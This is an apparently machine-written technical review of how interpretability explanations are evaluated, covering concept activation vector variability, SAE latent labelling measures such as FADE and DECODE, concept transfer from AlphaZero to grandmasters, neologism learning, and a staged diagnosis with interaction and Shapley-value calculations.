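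Van der Ben and colleagues argue that real specialisation cannot be the whole explanation, because rankings also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. But their experiment shows that scores can change just as much within one corpus. Separating real specialisation from variation between samples would require several draws from each corpus. If scores differ more between corpora than between draws from the same corpus, the latent probably behaves differently on them. One could also test each label on the other corpus. If the Wikipedia label predicts the latent well on Wikipedia but fails on the Pile, and the Pile label does the reverse, then both labels are partly right, and the latent responds to different things in the two collections.

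### Changing the concepts or their example images

Researchers met the same problem earlier with concepts that people choose. Network Dissection and concept activation vectors rely on a set of labelled images, called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022; CVPR 2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene-recognition network with two such datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

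Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels when it used ADE20k than when it used Pascal. It labelled one neuron a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. A simpler method explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one dataset, and by playthings and roads with the other. The network was the same in each comparison, so the differences came from the datasets. But a dataset supplies both the images and the list of concepts, and these comparisons do not always show which one caused the difference.

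Concept activation vectors gave a cleaner comparison, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used 32 concepts that both datasets contained. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08, even though both usually identified the concept well. For example, suppose images of a box raise two activations by the same amount. If the second activation varies widely among the other images in one dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset will rely on the first. The reverse happens if the first varies widely in the other dataset. The two vectors are then nearly perpendicular, although both classifiers work and the network has not changed. A single vector is therefore poor evidence of which direction the network uses to represent a concept.

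Their second finding is that the concepts chosen for explanations are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet and a shower, those concepts should be easier to learn than "bathroom". The team measured this with a form of average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The score is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in a standard probe dataset and 37.5 per cent for the scenes they were supposed to explain. On a bird dataset, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species. For all ten scenes that the team checked in detail, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

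However, the comparison favours the classes, because the scene network was trained on them from the start, while the concepts were learned only by a linear classifier on the features of a network trained for something else. Features from a scene-trained network gave similar results, but concepts with few labelled images would still be at a disadvantage. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a network uses a concept, but it does not show that the network lacks the concept.

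The third finding is about the people who read the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online and asked them to mark which concepts were present in images, then guess which of four classes the network had predicted. Different groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images per class instead.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
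|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct guesses of the network's prediction | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

When explanations contained more concepts, participants took longer and missed more of them, but predicted the network no better. A correct explanation can therefore still fail because readers do not recognise its concepts. The paper recommends using at most 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on participants' preferences. When they chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 and 6 per cent preferred 64. The recognition task tested no more than 32 concepts, and accuracy was already falling from 8 onwards.

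Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) later changed a smaller part of the procedure. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, they kept the images of a concept fixed and varied only the random images used for comparison. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. Their experimental results on images, text and tables were consistent with this.

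The score computed from the vector often did not become more stable in the same way. It depends only on whether a nudge along the vector raises or lowers the output for each picture, not by how much. If the effect on a picture is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of that effect and so change the score. Averaging the scores from *s* independent sets of random images reduces the variance in proportion to 1/*s*. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend one large set for a stable vector and several smaller sets for a stable score.

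More random images would not resolve the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal. As their number grows, the vector settles on a limit that depends on the concept images and on the collection that supplies the random ones, so two probe datasets can produce stable vectors that point in different directions. Nicolson and colleagues found that, on their artificial images, the vector for "stripes" could also depend on whether the stripes in the example images were on the left or the right.

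### Errors that every condition shares

A result can be stable across conditions and still be wrong, because an error present in every condition adds no variance. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the concept images never changed. If every picture of stripes had also contained grass, the vector would have converged to a mixture of stripes and grass, and more random images would only have made that mixture more stable. Similarly, a distortion shared by all 96 GPT-2 SAEs would count as stable.

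A shared error can make scores look more reliable. In the first worked example, the three latents scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in the first draw and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the second, with an ICC of 0.6. Suppose a gap in the scorer's knowledge of hockey lowers the third latent's score by 0.2 in both draws. The latents now differ more from one another, while each latent's scores vary no more between draws than before, so this labelling fault raises the ICC to 0.81.

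Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. Gemini Flash was the scorer in every condition, so their variance shares would not show its consistent misjudgements, or the effect of scoring cues like those Chen found if the cues were the same throughout. Varying the part that had stayed fixed can reveal such errors. The team did this with the model that rewrote the labels, which had also been Gemini Flash. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity and rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for detection. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, but the drop for purity suggests that some of its apparent robustness to wording came from using the same model to rewrite and score the labels.

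## Diagnosing single latents with several measures and human judges

A researcher can't tell from a low score alone how to repair a latent. Two labels can have the same score when one is too broad and the other too narrow, and neither narrowing nor widening a label will help if the latent mixes unrelated concepts. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring four properties of a latent and its label and looking at the pattern across the four measurements.

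### Four measures for one label

Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the latent. A language model writes new sentences that fit the label, and the researchers compare the latent's activity on these with its activity on random sentences from ordinary text. If AUROC is the probability that the latent is more active on a fitting sentence than on a random one, then

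$$\text{Clarity} = \lvert 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1 \rvert$$

This is 1 if the two sets separate completely and 0 if the latent is no more active on one than on the other. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept by their lowest values. (Ties have to count as half a win, because an SAE latent is zero on most text. The formula that Puri and colleagues print counts them as losses, which would give a latent that was never active a clarity of 1.)

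Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing sentences. For each latent, Puri and colleagues took 50 sentences that activated it most strongly and 450 with lower activity. GPT-4o mini rated whether each sentence expressed the label clearly, partly or not at all. They dropped the partial cases and compared the sentences that clearly expressed the label with those that didn't express it.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether sentences that do not fit the label also activate the latent strongly. For a threshold *j* on the latent's activity, let $p_j$ be the share of sentences above the threshold that fit the label, and $r_j$ the share of all fitting sentences that are above it. As the threshold falls,

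$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Faithfulness measures the latent's effect on the output. The researchers set the latent to several strengths, let the network continue 50 sentences each time, and count how many continuations express the label. If $R_0$ is the share with the latent switched off and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

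For example, an increase from 2 to 18 per cent gives 0.16, which is close to the average for the SAE latents they tested.

Their examples show how the pattern can point to a cause. One latent was active on phrases like "under his belt", but its label was just "belt". Sentences that a language model wrote about belts did not reliably activate it, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because few of the sampled sentences mentioned any other kind of belt. This latent is coherent and only needs a narrower label. Another latent had low responsiveness and purity because its label was far too broad. A third had low purity even though its label correctly named its main concept, which Puri and colleagues take as a clear sign of a mixed latent. Another, strongly active on "each" and on many unrelated words, had low clarity and purity.

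To see how far these patterns can be trusted, suppose the citation latent is active on 50 of 500 rated sentences, always with the same strength.

| | Active sentences that fit the label | Inactive sentences that fit | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label too broad ("numbers") | 50 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Latent mixes citations and hockey scores, label names only citations | 25 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
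| Label too narrow ("Supreme Court citations") | 15 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

Responsiveness separates the broad label from the mixed latent, although their purity is almost the same. But the mixed latent and the narrow label have the same pattern of scores, and clarity does not separate them either, since newly written citations would activate the latent in both cases. Someone has to read the active sentences that do not fit the label. Even then, rewriting the label can raise purity to 1 in both cases. The narrow label would become "citations of court cases", and the mixed latent's label would become "citations of court cases and hockey scores". Puri and colleagues explicitly allow labels of the second kind, so high purity does not show that a latent has a single concept.

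Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe the measures slightly differently in *Semantic Regexes*. They expect clarity to penalise broad labels, and responsiveness and purity to penalise narrow ones while tolerating labels that are slightly too broad. This fits the "belt" example, but the table shows that a very broad label also lowers responsiveness and purity when many inactive sentences fit it. They propose writing labels in a small formal language, with separate notations for an exact word, its grammatical variants and a whole category such as colours. These labels scored about as well as ordinary English ones and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 or 139 for two standard methods. A formal label also has to state whether it means the word "belt" or anything related to belts, which an English label can leave open.

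Comparing two sets of labels for the same dictionary gives some idea of how much the labelling contributes to low scores. For an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the labels on Neuronpedia had an average clarity of 0.43 and a purity of 0.60. Puri and colleagues wrote new labels with a different prompt and cleaner text, and the averages rose to 0.57 and 0.69. The dictionary had not changed, so the old labels were partly at fault. The team had used the same measures to improve the prompt, however, so other measures might show a smaller gain. When they used the new method on a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, the labels had a clarity of only 0.46. They suspect that larger dictionaries contain finer concepts, which are harder to put into words.

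They also found that a unit can score well on a single measure and still be mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 10% of neurons by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than neurons in general, and worse purity.

Low faithfulness is the hardest of the four results to interpret. The network may not use the latent, the latent's direction may be wrong, or the label may describe only the text that activates the latent. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. The unit helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based only on its input or only on its output would leave out one of the two topics.

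Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels by turning up one latent while the network generated text. A language model was given the latent's label and had to pick out this text from three sets, the other two of which were generated by turning up different latents. For SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, it picked correctly 49 per cent of the time with labels based on activating text and 56 per cent with labels based on the words that the latent's direction promotes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Labels that combined several kinds of evidence generally did best, so a low score on this test of faithfulness can be a reason to rewrite the label before retraining the SAE.

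### Testing a latent without a label

Clarity can be low because the label is wrong or because the latent is inactive on text it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these causes by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a latent and asked for ten new passages with the same properties. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. Adding an automatically written label to the request made the new passages activate the latent less often, apparently because many labels were too general.

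The main test covered 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9. Within that group, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Because each sensitivity was estimated from only ten passages, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3 per cent of the time. Some of the 82 low scores may therefore be due to chance, but a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would almost never score as low as 0.2.

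The passages that failed to activate a latent could have been poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 of them with real activating passages and passages written for other latents. People then compared each passage with the latent's examples without knowing where it came from. They could not distinguish 79 per cent of the failed passages from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real activating passages. The judges therefore thought that most of the failed passages belonged to the concept.

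This pattern of a good label score and low sensitivity suggests a dictionary fault such as absorption. It could also mean that the network processes the missed passages differently because of a clue the judges did not notice. A linear probe that recognised both the examples and the missed passages, and rejected other text, would support the dictionary explanation.

A latent can have high sensitivity and still mix concepts. If the citation latent is also active on hockey scores, its examples contain both, and so do the new passages, which all activate it. Purity would detect the hockey scores if the label mentioned only citations, but it could miss a Tax Court exception if the sampled text contained few Tax Court citations. The two tests therefore work best together.

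Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Wider dictionaries were also less sensitive in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka. These figures exclude latents that had fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens or were no longer active when the passages were shortened. In the SAEs with a million latents, this excluded 79 per cent. Rare latents and those that depend on a long context could be more or less sensitive than these averages.

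### Three experts and 16,384 latents

Language models write, rate or generate the text in all of these measures, so an error that the models share can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues designed their DECODE system to leave the decision to people. In their trial, three interpretability researchers sorted all 16,384 latents of an SAE on a late layer of Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they saw 20 activating passages, spread evenly over its range of strengths, and labels from three language models. Each label came with scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity to the passages.

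The experts worked in three stages:

1. **Pairs of latents.** The system lists latents whose directions are similar, by default with a cosine above 0.40. If two latents divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary, the expert marks them as *incoherent splitting*.
2. **Labels.** For each remaining latent, the expert looks for a pattern in the passages and checks whether the labels describe it. If they do, the latent is *well explained*.
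3. **Causes.** If the labels are inadequate, the expert chooses *missed syntax* when they omit a surface pattern such as a prefix, *missed context* when they omit a topic or tone, and *noisy activation* when the passages have no visible pattern.

Kim and colleagues attribute incoherent splitting and noisy activation to the SAE, and missed syntax and context to the explainer. The first stage can reveal faults that a test of one latent would miss. One expert compared a latent active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford" with another active only on "state". The second latent's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate, but the comparison showed that the first latent had an arbitrary gap.

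Each expert judged between 138 and 168 items in a session of about two hours, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest of the 16,384 latents. The table gives the number of latents each expert put in a final category by hand, then the total after the classifier had finished.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41; 8,403 | 40; 7,567 | 61; 7,319 |
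| Incoherent splitting | 26; 57 | 16; 18 | 14; 42 |
| Missed syntax | 3; 70 | 6; 1,187 | 4; 820 |
| Missed context | 2; 731 | 3; 243 | 2; 590 |
| Noisy activation | 16; 7,123 | 20; 7,369 | 25; 7,613 |

About half the latents were well explained. Noisy activation made up 84 to 89 per cent of the failures, and Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the SAE. The experts' totals for noisy activation are similar, but their totals for missed syntax range from 70 to 1,187. These larger numbers are based on very few judgements. The classifier added 729 latents to missed context after Expert 1 had found only two.

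### How reliable the categories were

Nobody knows the right category for each latent, so Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 latents that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one member of the research team each categorised these latents without seeing the experts' choices. The team member then read Claude's reasons before choosing the final category. The work took about eight hours, which was more time per latent than the experts had. But the result is largely one person's interpretation of categories their own team had defined, and Claude's reasons may have influenced it.

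They measured agreement with this set by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. This weights rare and common categories equally, so missed syntax and missed context together carry two-fifths of the weight, although they had only 16 and 11 latents in the set.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
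| Two experts and their classifiers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's judgements by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Categories from one expert's classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |

A single expert seems to add almost nothing to the automatic scores, but the experts and the scores made different mistakes. The scores alone correctly classified 84 per cent of the well-explained latents but only 10 per cent of the noisy ones, most of which they classified as well explained. The experts and their classifiers correctly classified 67 to 87 per cent of the noisy latents but missed more of the well-explained ones. Someone who wants to use only reliable latents would prefer the experts' errors.

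The classifiers did so badly partly because the reference set is hard. It contains only latents that an expert judged, and DECODE deliberately shows experts ambiguous ones. The test scores each expert's classifier on latents selected in another expert's session. The classifiers may do better on the thousands of easier latents outside the set, but nobody has measured this.

The classifier also has less information than the expert. It receives 11 numbers for each latent, such as label scores, the agreement between the three labels and statistics of the latent's activity, but not the passages. Different faults can produce the same numbers, as in the algebra of the 0.63 score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier fails when different faults look alike.

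The group's score of 0.62 measures how well people categorise latents they have read, and does not apply to the other 16,000. At least one expert had judged each latent in the reference set, so the classifiers contributed nothing to the score. It is also no higher than the experts' individual scores on the latents they had each judged by hand. Most of the improvement came from replacing the classifiers' categories with human ones, which corrected a net 158 categories over the three sessions. Majority votes on latents that several experts had judged added only nine corrections.

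Experts also disagreed about how strict to be. Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They mainly disagreed about whether to call a latent well explained or noisy, which is the distinction that matters most for the conclusion about the SAE.

The order in which people see the evidence can affect this decision. Two of the experts usually read the passages and formed an idea before looking at the labels. Expert 2 instead began with a summary of what the three labels had in common. For one latent the summary was "missing", and Expert 2 found few passages that matched it and marked the labels as inadequate. In the next stage Expert 2 noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the category to well explained. This happened with three latents, and Kim and colleagues attribute it to anchoring,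 a tendency to stay close to the first suggestion received. It is unclear whether the anchor caused the initial rejection, by making the expert look for the word "missing", or the later acceptance. Kim and colleagues recommend that such systems show the passages before the labels.

### Neither system can blame the network

Neither FADE nor DECODE has a category for a model fault. If the network itself confuses legal citations with hockey scores, the citation latent would have low purity in FADE and look mixed, and an expert using DECODE might classify it as noisy activation. Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the SAE for noisy activation, but that would not help here because the fault is in the network.

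The category may include other latents that retraining would not improve. Experts look for a pattern in the text that activates a latent, so they could judge a latent noisy even if it has a clear effect on the output, like the one that produces words about reputation. Kim and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest that output-based latents and latents with several concepts may need their own categories. A network's architecture can also force it to spread a readable quantity, such as the hour of the day, over latents that make little sense on their own.

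The result therefore shows only that, in most failures, an expert saw no pattern in the activating text or a classifier predicted that the expert would see none. It does not show that the SAE caused most failures. To blame the SAE for a particular latent, one would still have to show, for example with a linear probe, that the network separates the things the latent mixes.

### Noise or an unfamiliar concept

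An expert might also see no pattern because the concept is unfamiliar. In the last two stages of the DECODE trial, the experts spent about a minute on each judgement, which is time to recognise a known concept but hardly enough to learn a new one. Chess is a better test because AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, plays better than any person, and its choices are easy to compare with those of strong players.

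*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although the network was not trained on human games. Such concepts may be harder to find in the layers closest to the decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They found that early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and deeper layers with 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the lower accuracy could also mean that deeper layers still contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

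More direct evidence comes from the teaching experiment by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can use, and looked for concepts that explain AlphaZero's plans. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a direction *v* along which the preferred continuation always had higher activations. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after *t* moves of each continuation, they solved

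$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries favours a direction that depends on few neurons. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so in practice the left side must exceed the right by some margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

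Many directions found this way would be useless, so they first tested whether each one could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, where it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because directions from human games could reconstruct them at least as well as directions from AlphaZero's own games.

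Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
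| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this seems too small. If the 13 concepts are the sample, no set of whole-number gains that fits these counts has a standard error below about 0.32. Even with a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so an improvement this large would be fairly unlikely by chance.

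The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have become more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think that players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway. The experiment had no human counterpart to the student program that trained on random positions, but testing each grandmaster on a concept they had not studied would have provided one. If they had improved just as much on those puzzles, that would have meant they had learned AlphaZero's general style instead of its separate concepts.

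The concepts were also hard to put into words, even for the people who found them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move and later gave up its queen for a lasting advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, it made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. An explainer who saw only the positions might well have called the direction noisy.

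This makes it risky to assume that a latent with no visible pattern has no pattern, but it does not show how many noisy latents contain unfamiliar concepts. Schut and colleagues searched for directions that explain good plans and discarded nearly all of the candidates, whereas an SAE's latents have not been filtered in this way.

One could apply a similar test to a noisy latent in a language model. People would study passages that activate it and passages that do not, without seeing a label for the latent, and then sort new passages the same way. A control group would study the same passages with the categories shuffled. If the first group did better, the latent would have a pattern that people can learn. The pattern might still not be a single concept, since people could also learn to accept both citations and hockey scores. If the first group did no better, the latent might still not be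 noise, because the lesson might have been too short or the concept too far from what the group already knew.

### New words for a network's concepts

A chess player can use a concept without naming it, but people need a way to refer to a concept to discuss or check it. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words, arguing that familiar labels encourage confirmation bias. If researchers call a neuron the "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that the differences still need to be studied.

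They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its input embedding. The rest of the network stays fixed, so its answers do not change when nobody uses the word. The training data consist of requests *x* that contain the word, each with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The embedding $E_w$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the network favours the preferred answer. The word comes to stand for whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers, even if nobody can describe it.

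Two of their three experiments taught the model, Gemma, human ideas about the length and variety of its answers. The third tried to capture one of Gemma's own ideas in a new word. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and rated them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when asked for answers that were "extremely not" this word. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced an effusive recipe with "extremely" and a refusal with "extremely not". Gemma had often given refusals its lowest ratings, so the new word carried some information about how it rates answers. But a person still had to read the answers to work out what the word meant, and could describe them with ordinary English words such as "effusive" and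 "refusal".

This example fits an objection, discussed by Hewitt and colleagues, that existing words are enough if a description can be long. They concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to use regularly or combine easily with other words. That is a good reason to coin words, but the concession weakens the claim that ordinary language cannot express what a network has learned. A noisy latent may only need a longer label than the short phrase an explainer usually writes. New words would also have to be few, because people already miss many familiar concepts in longer explanations.

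*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) later described a questionnaire for getting models to explain their new words, with questions such as what kind of answers a word refers to. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the model's replies described that behaviour, although not every question worked for every word. The trained words were also better than a prompt with a few examples at making a model satisfy several requirements at once.

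Some of the explanations were useful only to the model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that a model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. This makes little sense to a person, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions made the answers much shorter. Automatic labelling could have the same problem. If one model acts as both explainer and scorer, it might write a label that helps it predict a latent's activity but tells people nothing. The high score would then hide a labelling fault, though human judges would notice it on the latents they read.

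The most recent of these studies, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), trains words for traits that people already recognise, to keep unwanted traits that a model learns in training out of its ordinary behaviour. It also trains each word as an output, so the model can use it in its own answers. None of these experiments began with a latent that judges had called noisy. To try this, one could train a word using texts that strongly activate the latent as the preferred answers and texts that do not as the rejected ones, then ask both the model and people what the word means. If the word made the model write new text that activated the latent, but people still could not tell that text from other text, the latent would have a consistent role that nobody yet understands.

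## Combining the tests into one diagnosis

A researcher with one uninterpretable concept does not need every test described so far, but the order matters. For example, rewriting a label is of little use until the researcher has checked that the score depends on the label at all.

In the later steps below, the researcher replaces one stage with a version known to be good and measures how much the result improves. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) uses this method on models that must work out a visual concept from a few example images. In one condition, the model gets a correct written list of each image's attributes. In another, it gets the attributes it read from the images itself. Nothing else differs, so the gap in accuracy is due to misreading the images.

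Substitution requires a measure that can be compared across dictionaries. The usual label score cannot, because it tests whether a label predicts the activity of one particular latent, and a new dictionary has different latents. A better measure tests whether readers can identify which passages contain a concept, here a legal citation, from only a unit's label and how strongly the unit activates on each passage. The readers can be people or a language model. Half of the passages contain a legal citation, and the rest include text likely to be confused with one, such as Bible verses and hockey scores.

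### A four-step procedure

| Step | Result | Likely fault | False verdict to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the label's score with random controls | No better than the controls | None yet, since the score is uninformative | Too few controls put the threshold in the wrong place |
| 2. Probe the network for the concept | The probe fails | Model | The concept is there, but the probe had the wrong layer, form or examples |
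| 3. Replace the dictionary with a supervised one | Readers' accuracy rises | Dictionary | The new units learned a clue from their training labels |
| 4. Put back the old dictionary and replace the label with a trusted one | Readers' accuracy rises | Labelling | A good description of a mixed latent hides a dictionary fault |
| Steps 3 and 4 together | Accuracy rises much more than the separate gains suggest | Dictionary and labelling | Either repair alone looks useless |

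Random controls show how high a score can be without a good explanation, but not whether a good explanation would score well. Scoring a few latents with obvious meanings, such as one active only on the word "Thursday", checks this. If they also score badly, the scorer or the test passages are at fault.

The number of controls also matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used SAEs to look for quirks deliberately trained into a small language model. It estimated the noise floor, the score to expect when there is nothing to find, from only seven control scores. Some of the estimated floors were higher than every control score, and others were lower than several of them. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend repeating the scoring on several random draws of passages. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the best latents in two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected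 by chance. For a single latent, the spread of its scores across the draws serves the same purpose.

In the second step, a probe can fail because its training examples were too narrow. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained several types of concept bottleneck network to sort cartoon robots into two classes. One relevant concept was whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat. Feet came in ten shapes, but the training robots had only six. In one type of network, probes trained on the six familiar shapes were between 30 and 90 per cent accurate on the other four. A probe trained on the unfamiliar shapes reached 99 per cent. The network encoded the concept for these robots, but in a form that its output stage had not learned to use. A citation probe trained only on state court cases could fail on federal cases for the same reason.

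The replacement in the third step should be a supervised dictionary, because another SAE might do better or worse by luck. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used the same test on 15 dictionaries to see whether their directions could change a network's output in the intended way. All of them did better than random directions of the same length, but by different margins. Reconstruction quality did not predict which ones would work.

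For the fourth step, a trusted label comes from someone who has read passages from the latent's whole range of strengths, and similar passages on which it is inactive. Good average accuracy does not make a labeller trustworthy, so it is worth testing the labeller on the concept in question. In the robot experiments, a language model and a simulated expert each judged about 80 per cent of the concepts correctly. With the standard network, the expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11 per cent. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often.

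A person still has to read the passages at this step. Kim and colleagues, whose DECODE system also works in stages, found no single criterion that could reliably sort the remaining failures before someone had inspected them.

### Why repairing one stage at a time misleads

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an SAE has merged legal citations with Bible verses in one latent, and the explainer has labelled it "Supreme Court citations". Readers using this label have an accuracy of 0.58. An accurate label, "legal citations and Bible verses", raises it only to 0.60, because readers still cannot tell which of the two a passage contains. If the latent is replaced with a unit that responds only to legal citations, but the same labelling method again describes it too narrowly, accuracy is 0.70. With an accurate label for the new unit, accuracy is 0.90.

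Someone who tried each repair separately would see gains of 0.02 and 0.12. They would conclude that the label hardly matters, and expect both repairs together to give 0.72. The difference between this and the actual 0.90 is the interaction:

$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{dictionary}} - S_{\text{label}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 0.90 - 0.70 - 0.60 + 0.58 = 0.18$$

Working backwards from the repaired explanation exaggerates both faults. Restoring only the old label lowers the score by 0.20, and restoring only the old dictionary lowers it by 0.30. These drops add up to 0.50, but the two repairs together raised the score by only 0.32.

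Repairs can interact a little even if they work independently. Suppose that each one multiplies the accuracy above chance by a fixed factor. Repairing the label raises it from 0.08 to 0.10, a factor of 1.25, and repairing the dictionary raises it from 0.08 to 0.20, a factor of 2.5. Together they would raise it to 0.25, for an accuracy of 0.75. The remaining 0.15 arises because an accurate label is much more useful once the unit is clean.

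One way to divide the total gain is to average each repair's contribution over both possible orders:

$$\text{label: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11 \qquad \text{dictionary: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.12 + 0.30) = 0.21$$

These shares, which add up to 0.32, are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which uses them to explain investment results, gives an example in which considering the factors in only one order gives all the credit to the first. However, *n* stages require 2ⁿ measurements, so adding the network as a third stage raises the number from four to eight.

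The shares are a poor guide to what to repair next. If only one repair is possible, the relevant comparison is between a gain of 0.12 from replacing the dictionary and 0.02 from improving the label. Once the dictionary has been replaced, a better label can be expected to add 0.20. Estimating all these figures precisely also takes a lot of data. If each of the four accuracies came from 100 independent judgements, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.09, half the size of the interaction. With 1,000 judgements each, it would be about 0.03.

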